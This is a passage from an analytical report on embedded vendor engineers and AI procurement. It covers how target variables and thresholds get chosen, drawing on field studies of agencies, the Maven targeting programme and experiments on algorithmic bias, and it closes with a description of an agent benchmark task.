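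Judelson describes an engagement in which the client's staff barely took part and, for the first 6 to 12 months, didn't use Palantir's product at all. A small Palantir team combined the client's data, built prototypes, did the analysis itself and briefed the chief executive directly. The team therefore chose what the chief executive saw, though the chief executive kept the right to decide. The client was presumably satisfied, since the engagement led to a deal worth over $100 million.

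### What the vendor gains

Companies that sell access to AI models often charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, so they earn more when a client's system runs more. The investor's essay *What happens when technology evolves faster than your sales process can adapt?* describes embedded engineers as "selling usage & outcomes". These two aims can conflict. For example, an engineer might have a model read every claimant's full file each week when a simple rule would catch the same errors. But using more tokens can also be worthwhile. An OpenAI engineer at BBVA proposed having AI agents check other agents' output, which uses more tokens and seems to have made the bank's tool more accurate.

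Palantir's executives are especially critical of charging by the token. Ryan Taylor, the chief revenue officer, said on the August call that companies without Palantir were running up token charges "without any correlation to value". Taylor was attacking competitors, and Evans, who reports the remark, writes admiringly of Palantir, so it is poor evidence of how the AI laboratories' engineers behave.

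Embedded work also gives the vendor a product to sell to other clients. At Palantir, on-site engineers were supposed to solve one client's problem without worrying about anyone else's, while a core team generalised the solution "with the goal of selling it elsewhere", according to *Reflections on Palantir*. Much of Foundry, the company's main commercial platform, began as tools to automate the engineers' chores. OpenAI likewise asks its government engineers to turn working patterns into reusable tools and to send feedback to its research and product teams.

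Clients benefit when they inherit solutions the vendor worked out elsewhere, but lose when their needs are unusual. Ramp, a financial-software company, expects its embedded engineers to help decide when to build something custom and when to speed up larger existing projects, according to an advertisement Orosz quotes. Ted Mabrey, Palantir's head of global commercial business, told Stratechery how hard it was to get a developer who answers to 350 customers to do urgent work for one of them. A target variable that exists in every benefits agency's database would be easier to reuse than one that suits a single agency.

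The vendor's people also say openly that they want each account to grow. Judelson writes that the embedded team's main goal was to fix whatever blocked customers from adopting the product, or to build what could "unlock new growth". Palantir had engineers do the selling instead of a formal sales team. Y Combinator's *The FDE Playbook for AI Startups with Bob McGrew* (2025) advises, "You want to drive the contract size up", so that the work becomes more valuable to this customer and to future ones. Mabrey describes starting with one narrow problem, putting an application into use within six to eight weeks, and expanding from there.

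When the interviewer asked whether this was "the world's best lock-in", Sankar preferred the word "sticky". He said customers do ask whether they could leave, and that Palantir is committed to making it possible. He also wants clients to find Palantir the cheapest place to solve their next problem because their data is already there. A client could stay for that reason and be well served, but each new application would raise the cost of switching suppliers.

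The investors in OpenAI's Deployment Company include private-equity firms, and OpenAI says that its investment and consulting partners together sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A client's owner may therefore also own part of the vendor. Such an owner would bear some of the cost of overselling, so it has a reason to stop the engineers from doing it. But the client's managers may find it awkward to turn the engineers away.

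Vendors argue that embedding keeps them accountable. Mabrey calls accountability for results the main service that embedded engineers provide to Palantir, because they are on site to see whether the software worked. Sankar adds that Palantir absorbs much of the cost of installation and so has a strong incentive to make it quick. In *Who are Palantir FDEs?*, a thread on the company's forum, an engineer with 14 years in the role describes the job as "signing up for the outcome" rather than delivering a fixed list of components. This argument is serious because a supplier that leaves after installation may never learn that its product failed.

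Judelson's test of a feature is whether people use it, since they will ignore one they don't care about and the engineers will know at once. That works well for software that tracks aircraft parts, because the people using it suffer when it is wrong. At the benefits agency, though, the users are investigators, so the test misses the experience of claimants whom the system wrongly flags. Investigators could rely heavily on a bad fraud score, and the vendor would count it as a success.

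### Engineers on the government's own payroll

In November 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice placed three of its own forward-deployed engineers, employed as civil servants, in prisons, probation offices and courts. In *Announcing the first UK government Forward Deployed Engineers*, James and Lhuillier argue that government technology has often reached its users through layers of intermediaries, researchers and workshops. They expect an engineer who watches a probation officer use 15 systems to write one report to build something better. They lead the unit that the engineers joined, and because they wrote at the start of the work, they offer plans but no results.

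Their reasoning is almost identical to Palantir's, but they have no product to sell, which makes it harder to dismiss the distrust of written specifications as a sales technique. It also suggests that a client can get an engineer's first-hand knowledge of the work without a vendor's interest in expanding the account. What the engineers learn in one prison stays with the ministry when they move to the next. But the choice of employer doesn't settle who approves a threshold, and James and Lhuillier don't address that question. The engineers will sit beside prison officers, who can object to a design much more easily than prisoners can.

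Forrester also recommends that clients eventually employ these engineers themselves. Its example is Uber, which built its own team and cut the time to allocate capital across 150 cities from 15 hours to 30 minutes. But Forrester thinks almost no company can yet staff such a team alone, so temporary help from a vendor makes sense. Even the Palantir engineer on the forum is most excited by teams that customers set up internally, often to work alongside Palantir's.

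### The objection to Claude Corps

Small charities are among the organisations least able to hire their own engineers. Anthropic is spending $150 million on Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 fellows trained to use Claude in nonprofits for a year (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). At least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free Claude credits. The fellows are early in their careers, don't need a particular degree and will mostly coach staff, so they are not embedded engineers in the full sense. They could still influence which tasks a charity gives to AI and which company's AI it uses.

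Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, objected to AI companies regulating themselves and defining their own charitable mandate, saying "the fox can't guard the henhouse". DeVaan believes the public should do this instead. The fellowships are a small example of the problem, because Anthropic has decided that these nonprofits need help with AI and is paying for help with its own AI.

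Gamboa reports no direct reply to DeVaan. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company might make choices that conflict with its commercial interests and would be open about them. She also promised an evaluation after the first year, though Gamboa doesn't say who will conduct it. Michael Ellison, who runs CodePath, the nonprofit managing the programme, argued that charities, schools and governments adopt technology late and need people to help them. That is a good reason to send fellows, but it doesn't address DeVaan's point about who sets the mandate.

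Jennifer Blatz, whose nonprofit network StriveTogether will host two fellows, wants staff to understand that AI is "a tool – not the whole strategy". This suggests that StriveTogether means to keep its own goals. Blatz also hopes the fellows will help standardise the use of AI across the network, which spans 27 states. If they do, many organisations that never met the fellows could follow their early choices.

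### Two figures for one factory

Palantir's insiders give different figures for their best-known success, the company's work with Airbus. The former engineer credits the software with helping to quadruple the pace of A350 production, while Mabrey cited a 33% increase for 2017 when talking to Stratechery. They may be describing different periods, but neither gives a starting figure or separates the software's contribution from everything else Airbus did to build more planes.

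Failed projects probably get less attention, because vendors have little reason to publicise them and engineers who left after a bad year are less likely to write memoirs. The clients' side is also largely missing. The Airbus story covers the chief executive's problem and the finished software, but leaves out who decided what counted as finished work on a plane and whether the people building the plane agreed.

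## Field studies of agencies, vendors and engineers at work

Researchers who have watched AI projects, or interviewed the people working on them, can sometimes show how an objective changed between the first meeting and the finished code. But they have studied few organisations, and only those that gave them permission.

### How "better leads" became a credit score above 500

The most detailed account is Passi and Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). One of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American internet company, which they call DataVector. Its central data-science team had eight to eleven members and took on projects for the businesses DataVector owned. The researcher conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of field notes.

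One of those businesses, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The target changed several times over the following months.

| What the teams wanted to know | What led them there |
|---|---|
| Is this a good lead? | CarCorp wanted to keep its dealers |
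| Can this person get a loan? | Business staff agreed that a good lead brings a dealer business |
| Which dealer would lend to this person? | Dealers had different approval rules |
| What is this person's credit score? | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
| Is the score above 500? | Suppliers reported scores in ranges that overlapped |

CarCorp handled nearly two million leads that year, but dealers gained little by reporting their lending decisions. The data scientists said they couldn't match people to dealers without those decisions and told CarCorp to start collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict from the data they already had.

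They settled on credit scores, which CarCorp had for about a tenth of its leads. American law stopped it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without people's consent, so it relied on ranges from its suppliers. One supplier might put a person with a score of 510 in the range 476–525, while another put the same person in 501–550. CarCorp's business analysts then said the data scientist only had to sort people into two groups, above and below 500, because market research and industry lore suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve people in the higher group.

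Many people were in the range 476–525, which straddles the cutoff, and the best models did little better than chance. The team considered buying more data from the credit bureau Experian but couldn't tell whether it would help without paying for it first. DataVector halted the project two months later.

The choice of target would have mattered to borrowers. If the team had matched people to dealers, someone with a score of 480 could still have reached a dealer who had lent to similar people before. With the cut-off, CarCorp might never have passed that person's details to anyone. But matching would also have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they usually refused. Passi and Barocas don't think either target is clearly fairer, and the staff never explicitly debated the question.

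Everyone involved at CarCorp worked for the same corporate group, with no outside client to sell AI to, but the target still moved a long way from the original aim, mostly because of the data. So when an embedded engineer's target variable differs from what the sponsor asked for, the difference alone is poor evidence that the vendor's interests caused it. The engineer at the benefits agency chose recovered overpayments because the agency had plenty of records of them, much as CarCorp's teams let the available data shape their target.

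The data scientists ruled out matching when they judged the data too thin, but the threshold of 500 came from the business side. A client's staff can therefore supply a crucial number without anyone asking how it will affect the people who fall below it.

An outsider who read only the final code would have seen the cut-off but nothing about the dealers. Later interviews have a similar weakness. When a business analyst explained the failure that November, he described the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, which was a problem with the last target rather than the original aim. Passi and Barocas saw similar behaviour in several other projects, but they chose this one because its changes were especially visible, so the changes in most projects are probably harder to notice.

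### Caseworkers arrive late

Public agencies are harder for researchers to access. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, identified 19 American agencies that had used or considered AI in areas such as child welfare and policing. Four replied to the researchers' emails, and three took part. The 90-minute sessions with 16 people combined an interview with an exercise in planning future decisions about AI. Twelve of the 16 were agency leaders or in-house developers and analysts, two managed frontline staff and two were frontline workers.

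The frontline participants said they'd had no chance to influence what a model should predict, or whether workers could use their own judgement about its output. Developers did ask some frontline managers whether the variables with the most weight in a model made sense. Frontline workers usually joined later, to pilot the finished tool. One said colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it, perhaps because they were short of time, didn't know what feedback the developers wanted, or were afraid of insulting them.

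This supports Bovens and Zouridis's prediction that system designers gain discretion at caseworkers' expense, whoever employs the designers. The agencies that shut caseworkers out of these choices were building their own tools. An embedded engineer who sits with caseworkers from the first week might do better, since they could object before the engineer chose a target variable. But people who are afraid of insulting a developer may be even less frank with one at the next desk. The evidence on this point is thin, because it comes from at most four people, and an agency's own contact chose whom the researchers met.

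Frontline workers had practical worries about the tools, but leaders and developers tended to attribute their doubts to a fear of losing their jobs or a poor grasp of the technology. One worker resented hearing that the tool only required staff to "push a button", when somebody had to enter the data consistently for it to work. At another agency, a researcher had warned about this extra work, and colleagues suggested a system that would fill in the fields automatically. Although the agency wrote its own models, its developers couldn't build this system because they didn't control the data-entry software.

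Technical staff don't always decide whether a system is used. One manager's team had developed a risk score for reports of child maltreatment, but a director stopped the agency from using it. The director had once been a teenage parent from a minority group whose family had come to the attention of child services, and doubted that the algorithm would have helped. The manager thought it would have rated the family as very low risk. The director had the formal authority to stop a finished system without having to win a technical argument.

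Agencies can also create powerful intermediaries of their own. *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector*, based on 30 interviews in one large public institution, found that AI increased the influence of "hybrid" analysts who worked inside operational teams.

Buying from a vendor adds another obstacle. One city in Kawakami and colleagues' study used a vendor's tool to assess the condition of its roads, and a council member noticed that the scores favoured repairs in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked why, the vendor said the information was proprietary. The city's staff said they struggled to know what to demand in a contract before a tool existed, and that a vendor could abandon the deal if it disliked their demands. Most of the detail comes from one official at one city, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

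### Buying AI without a review

In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) studied how cities acquire such tools. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees in seven cities, mostly in technology departments, and read the cities' purchasing rules and contract templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities couldn't develop their own AI.

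In a full procurement, a city describes what it needs and invites vendors to submit proposals. Several employees score the proposals, the highest-scoring vendors give demonstrations, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. In some cities the council must then approve the contract. This process gives lawyers, technology staff and sometimes the public a chance to ask questions, but cities can acquire AI without going through it.

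An employee with a government purchasing card can buy anything below a certain price, which varies by city. The rule is based on the assumption that cheap purchases carry little risk, which holds for office chairs but less well for AI. One city ran a trial of generative AI for just five dollars. Employees can also sign up for free tools, and companies, foundations and universities donate others. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive-policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without renegotiating the terms.

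In the last route, a vendor adds an AI feature to software the city already uses, so the city doesn't have to buy anything. Some of these features are deep inside systems the city can't easily do without. Employees in several cities had struggled to switch such features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

Johnson and colleagues conclude from 19 interviews that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process. They may well be right, but the interviews can't establish this because nobody counted the purchases. The interviews are much better evidence that informal routes exist and that some cities have closed them. One city sends everything involving a vendor, including donations, through a central review. In another, technology staff might learn of a small purchase only after a department had made it.

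Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat procurement as policymaking, but that would not affect a tool that never goes through procurement. Work by embedded engineers usually costs too much to buy with a purchasing card, so a city would probably review the original contract. The greater risk is that an engineer later adds a language model to an existing case-management system. This may change what the system does to residents without requiring a new purchase, so it would not trigger a new review. A city would need a rule that requires review of changes as well as purchases.

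Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and several employees regretted the terms after harm appeared. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and found that its contract allowed only five support calls. A client with vendor engineers on site wouldn't have that problem. It could also try a system on its own data before committing to a large contract, as long as it was still free to decline after the trial.

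Three of the cities had set up separate AI reviews, but not all reviewers could stop a purchase. Rebecca (a pseudonym), who oversaw data and analytics in a city that required these reviews, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance. The vendor called the information proprietary, and she refused to buy the system. In cities where reviewers could not block purchases, many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

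Information wasn't enough without someone who could interpret it. Jennifer, who managed a privacy programme in a large city, described asking vendors for a statistical measure of how well a model fits its data, then not knowing whether the number they gave her was good. Her city was in between the two cases in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a client either learns what an option would bring or doesn't.

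Some cities learned by testing systems themselves. When the vendor of a gunshot-detection system provided neither performance results nor advice on measuring performance, one city's staff devised their own measures. Hugo, another city's chief information officer, welcomed such testing because it built local expertise and guarded against selective reporting. Seven of the 19 participants thought vendors should do the monitoring. Johnson and colleagues side with Hugo, and his is the better view because a vendor has little reason to look hard for results that could lose it the contract.

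The researchers recruited cities through professional contacts, and seven of the eight they invited agreed, a far higher rate than Kawakami and colleagues got by emailing strangers. Recruiting through contacts probably also favored cities unusually interested in governing AI, and large cities were overrepresented. Smaller places with fewer staff may well have weaker controls.

### What vendors put in writing

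Some governments now ask vendors to complete a FactSheet published by the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. It has 23 open-ended questions about matters such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from one to three by how much they disclosed.

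Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. But 22 got the lowest score for describing their training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". More than half of the FactSheets contained no performance results, and most of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. Vendors that gave figures had tested on private data, so an agency couldn't compare products. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which would interest a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

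The scores measure disclosure, so a vendor with a low score may still have tested its system carefully. Vendors gave several reasons for not disclosing more. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets, and public-records laws could expose other documents, so competitors might read whatever a vendor wrote. One vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge". Others had built their products on another company's language model and didn't know what data had gone into it.

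Some vendors were more forthcoming once they trusted the agency. A privacy specialist described one that answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship". Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation, followed by independent audits or trials. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which may have made them sympathetic to the FactSheet, but their scores reflect poorly on it.

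Embedded engineers could make such conversations much easier. An engineer can tell agency staff in person how a system failed last week, which a vendor would be reluctant to put in a public document. But residents, journalists and the next official in the job would not learn about the failure unless somebody wrote the explanation down.

### Palantir and the Los Angeles police

The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), a client that used Palantir's software. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) draws on two and a half years of fieldwork there. According to a brief from the University of Texas at Austin, she interviewed 75 people between 2013 and 2015, including officers, civilian staff and employees of surveillance-technology companies. She also watched data analysts at work and rode in patrol cars. She continued the fieldwork until 2018 for a later book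 (Impact of Social Sciences Blog, *Book Review*, 2020).

Brayne studied how data changes policing, so she reports more about what the system did than about who chose each setting. She found that the police had begun to supplement their own judgements of risk with scores, and to use data to predict crime as well as investigate it. Automatic alerts let them watch far more people. They also combined databases that had been separate, including some from outside criminal justice, and the combined data covered people who had never had direct contact with the police. According to *Nightmarish Implements* in the New Rambler Review, Palantir's platform made this "dragnet" surveillance possible.

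Combining databases determines whom a search can find, though it can look like routine technical work. An engineer who links a new source to the platform may let officers find thousands more people without anyone changing the department's written policy on whom to watch.

Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports from Brayne's book that the LAPD used Palantir and other services to create its own programmes, so Palantir did not necessarily set the department's aims. One of these programmes, LASER, was supposed to pick out violent people with "laser-like precision", and the police also compiled "Chronic Offender Bulletins". Somebody had to decide what made a person violent or an offender chronic. Brayne calls the whole chain of technology use "mired in discretionary choices", which fits a mix of police and vendor decisions better than control by either.

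Brayne also sets out two theories of why organisations adopt such tools. One is that they want to work more efficiently, and the other is that they want to look modern because other organisations have already adopted the tools. The second motive would weaken a client's supervision of its vendor, because a department that gains prestige just by having the software has less reason to find out whether it works.

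### Engineers with the 18th Airborne Corps

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, developed the Maven Smart System with several companies. The software uses AI to help soldiers find possible targets in images and sensor data, then passes each request to strike through the chain of command for approval. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI into military operations.

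Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They don't report how many people they interviewed. The Corps gave them data and access under an agreement, and they set out to learn why the project had succeeded. Their account is therefore likely to be favourable, and to cover the obstacles the team overcame more fully than any it didn't.

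Palantir's engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises and went with them on several deployments abroad. They taught soldiers to use the system and asked which features helped or annoyed them. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who quickly improved it. This is good evidence for the vendors' claim that engineers learn things on site that they could not have learned from any written specification.

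The Corps also controlled the conditions under which the engineers worked. Development ran in 90-day cycles, timed to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. These began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The officer in charge, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, could set new goals for each cycle instead of holding vendors to fixed requirements. He was an experienced artilleryman who also understood AI and army contracting, so he could judge much of what the engineers told him.

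Soldiers could reject what they were given, and some switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. The programme also hired a separate company, MORSE, to test the software continuously, so the developers weren't the only ones evaluating their work.

The programme sometimes gave several vendors the same task and compared the results, as it did for image-recognition algorithms, cloud services and user interfaces. At least 21 companies took part, and a contractor called ECS Federal could quickly add or drop them. A vendor that knows a rival is attempting the same task has a strong reason to listen to soldiers' complaints. But ECS Federal was itself a vendor, so the client had handed part of the choice of vendors to one of them.

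Competition was also weaker in the part of the system where Palantir worked. Palantir started as a subcontractor to ECS Federal and came to share the lead role as it became the main supplier of the interface and workflow software. Replacing that software would mean retraining everyone, because soldiers see every image and send every request through it, while replacing an image-recognition algorithm may barely change their daily routine. The Corps may therefore have had less freedom to change supplier there than the number of companies suggests.

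Some companies worked at a loss or before they had a finished contract. Probasco sees this as evidence of commitment to the mission, and the employees she met were clearly proud of the work. The practice also resembles donating tools to cities without a review. A client that relies on unpaid work may later find it awkward to turn the supplier down, and small companies can't afford to compete on those terms.

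General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the Corps, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting rather than by software milestones, so the client chose the measure of success. Probasco reports that a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. She doesn't publish the system's technical details because it is in military use, and the comparison doesn't include error rates.

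Army leaders hope that units will eventually make a thousand "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Speed is much easier to measure in an exercise than the quality of a decision to strike, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding the measurable part of a job applies even when the client is firmly in charge.

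### What the police could not rehearse

The Corps' greatest advantage over a police department was probably that it could test the software in exercises, where the organisers can know where the targets are and check whether the software found them. A police department can't run an exercise to find out whether someone on a list of chronic offenders would have committed another crime. If officers then watch that person more closely, they may record more offences and take these as proof that the list was right.

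Feedback is also easier to get from soldiers than from people in a police database. A soldier who loses sight of a vehicle in bad weather can complain to the engineer that afternoon. Police officers can complain about a slow search or a confusing screen, but they may never learn that a record belongs to the wrong person. Someone who has never dealt with the police is unlikely to know the record exists. The army has a similar problem, since the people most harmed by a mistaken strike don't take part in Scarlet Dragon.

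The contrast is less sharp in choosing between vendors. The LAPD used other services besides Palantir, and the Corps came to depend on Palantir for the software that connected everything.

Other clients could copy some of what the Corps did. The benefits agency could hold back a set of old cases that experienced investigators had already examined closely, including cases where they found no wrongdoing, and test each new version of the fraud score on them every 90 days. It could pay someone other than the vendor to run the test, and let caseworkers switch the score off. It would still need an official who, like Colonel O'Callaghan, understood the work, the software and the contract, and few agencies have one.

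The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2022 that the Maven team had managed its contracts successfully, but urged it to document its methods more thoroughly. Much of the Corps' control depended on particular officers and the relationships they had built. Without good records, their successors would struggle to learn why the team had chosen a particular algorithm or threshold.

Maven is much more firmly established in the military in 2026 than it was when Probasco wrote. She warned that the Corps' version lacked guaranteed long-term funding. According to CSET, the research centre that published her report, the Pentagon has since decided to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, which normally brings a regular place in the defence budget. The U.S. Department of War reports that Scarlet Dragon now takes place three times a year, and that in exercise 26-1 an artillery brigade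 received targeting data through Maven while practising the rapid deployment of a rocket launcher by air. Secure funding should make it easier to keep testing and training. It may also make the main supplier harder to replace, because many more units will have built their routines around its software.

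## Experiments on how the builder's choices change what a system does

Field researchers can watch a team choose a target or a threshold, but they rarely see what the system would have done with a different choice. In an experiment, researchers can change one choice, keep everything else the same and count who gains and who loses, which in the simplest case takes only arithmetic.

### One model, several thresholds

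Suppose the benefits agency's fraud model gives each claim a calibrated risk, meaning that about 30% of the claims it scores at 30% really are fraudulent. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging an honest claimant (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a fraud (a false negative). If a claim's risk is p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the claimant is honest with probability 1 − p. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever p is above the threshold

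t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The agency has 10,000 claims. Of these, 9,000 have a 5% risk of fraud, 800 have a 30% risk and 200 have a 70% risk, so the expected number of frauds is 830.

| Cost of a missed fraud, relative to a wrongful flag | Threshold | Claims flagged | Frauds caught | Honest claimants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 4 times as high | 0.2 | 1,000 | 380 | 620 |
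| 20 times as high | 0.048 | 10,000 | 830 | 9,170 |

Every row uses the same model and data. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 240 more frauds and puts 560 more honest people under suspicion. Data on past claims can't determine whether that is a good trade-off. An engineer who sets the threshold to 0.2 without showing the sponsor this table has made that decision for the client.

If the engineer instead sets the threshold to flag only the 200 cases that investigators can handle, the agency will act as though a missed fraud were less than about two and a third times as bad as a wrongful flag, even if nobody there believes that. This may be unavoidable while the agency is short of investigators, but it should revisit the threshold when it hires more.

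The formula also assumes that the model predicts the right thing. If half of the recovered overpayments it learned from were honest mistakes, the 380 "frauds" in the middle row would include 190 people who had made a mistake on a form, and the agency would wrongly suspect 810 people instead of 620. No threshold can separate these people from the actual frauds, because the model gives both groups the same scores.

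### A health tool that predicted cost

The best-known measurement of a target variable's effects comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The study examined a commercial tool that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as the attention of a dedicated nurse. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. The vendor had trained this one to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need.

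The tool predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. American health care spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs, even though the tool didn't use race as an input.

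Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients according to each model.

| Target variable | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
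| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-priority group. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because each of the three models was the best at finding what it was trained to predict. An acceptance test based on cost would have favoured the model trained to predict cost.

The study's most quoted figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients getting extra help, come from a separate simulation that measured the size of the gap. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. No retrained model achieved that result.

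Doctors could correct the tool's selections, but their judgement made up for very little of the effect of its target. The hospital sent them the details of every patient in the top 45% and asked whether the programme would help. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been enrolled at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been chosen.

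Convenient data seems enough to explain why the tool predicted cost, as in the car-loan project that Passi and Barocas watched. The programme was partly meant to save money, and cost figures are readily available in insurance records. A hospital's own staff would have been tempted to use them too. The evidence doesn't support blaming the vendor's commercial interests, because non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools that also predicted cost.

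The researchers contacted the vendor, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients in that larger group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers had no financial ties to the vendor and worked on the fix unpaid.

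New York's insurance and health regulators reacted more sharply, calling on UnitedHealth, which supplied the tool as Impact Pro, to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In their letter, they objected to judging current patients by past spending, as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports.

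Obermeyer has said the repair is technically simple, because "you just rerun the algorithm with another variable". He told a reporter, in an article stored by the AI Incident Database, that the hard part is choosing that variable. This favours embedding, because choosing a good target requires knowledge of the field and of what the client's records contain, and an engineer working inside a hospital can acquire both. A vendor that sells the same finished product to every hospital has less opportunity to acquire this knowledge.

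### Correcting a model from the outside

The researchers could trace the fault because they had the tool's inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later health records. A client may have only the scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such a client can achieve.

Researchers worked with a public college in Ontario that uses purchased software to predict which new students won't complete their programmes, so that advisers can offer help. The college's staff can't see or change how the software chooses its model. The researchers couldn't experiment on the live system, so they built a model of the same general type from 168,550 student records and treated it as a black box. They applied six published corrections to its outputs and measured the results on 42,138 held-back records. Five of the corrections used only the scores, the students' demographic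 groups and past outcomes. The sixth also used the college's data on each student to build a second model.

If the model predicts that a struggling student will succeed, that student will never appear on an adviser's list. Among students who did not complete, the model missed 56% of the women and 41% of the men before any correction.

One correction was meant to make the model equally good at recognising successful women and successful men. It raised the recognition rate above 99% for both, but only by predicting success for nearly everyone. The model then missed 84% of the struggling women and 73% of the struggling men. A dashboard that showed only the recognition rate for successful people would indicate an improvement, which McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre".

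Another correction set a separate cut-off for each group so that the model would predict success for about half of the group. This made the groups' predicted success rates nearly equal, but it also flagged about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term, and advisers could no longer tell from the list whom to see first.

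Two corrections widened the gap they were supposed to close. Both included a rule that treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group at this college, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 77%. A college that bought the correction as a package probably wouldn't find the rule.

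McConvey and colleagues then changed the rule so that both corrections favoured the group with the lowest rate of predicted success. One now narrowed the gap from 16 percentage points to 8.6, though the model missed more struggling domestic students than before. The other made no changes. The two remaining corrections had little effect in any version of the test.

Some of this is mathematical, and access to the model would not remove it. Suppose the benefits agency uses a risk threshold of 20% in two districts with 1,000 claims each. In the first, 500 claims have a risk of 30% and the rest have a risk of 5%. In the second, only 100 have a risk of 30% and the rest have a risk of 5%. The scores are accurate in both districts, but the agency will flag 42% of honest claimants in the first and 8% in the second. To equalize those rates without flagging everyone or no one, the agency must use different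 thresholds or distort the scores, a choice an engineer can explain but not eliminate.

The study doesn't show how much better a client with full access would do, because the researchers never tried retraining the model or changing its target. They also couldn't compare their model's predictions with those of the college's real system, and they don't expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. The target is also questionable, because the college counts a student who transfers to another institution as unsuccessful, along with one who runs out of money. None of the six corrections could change that definition.

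A client should find out exactly what it will receive. Calibrated scores let it set its own threshold, which it can't do with only a list of flagged names. An embedded engineer with access to the model could also change the target, if somebody at the client knows to ask.

### AI agents in the engineer's job

The project behind the Oracle study took one engineer four months, so experiments on human engineers would be slow and expensive. Researchers have started using AI agents as the builders instead, because an agent can attempt the same project many times under different conditions.

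*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents 95 tasks built from 20 business scenarios, which industry experts had adapted from real projects in China, Singapore and the United States. In one, a vice president at a drilling company wants an AI success story for a board meeting in November and asks for a daily summary email and a chat box called "Ask your wells". The vice president excludes the system that records the causes of drilling delays from the project. But that system wrongly attributes some delays to a contractor, the contractor disputes the bill, and the company loses a month's credit each time. To help, the agent must find the relevant rule in the contract, check its reading with a cost engineer and get approval from someone who is away that week.

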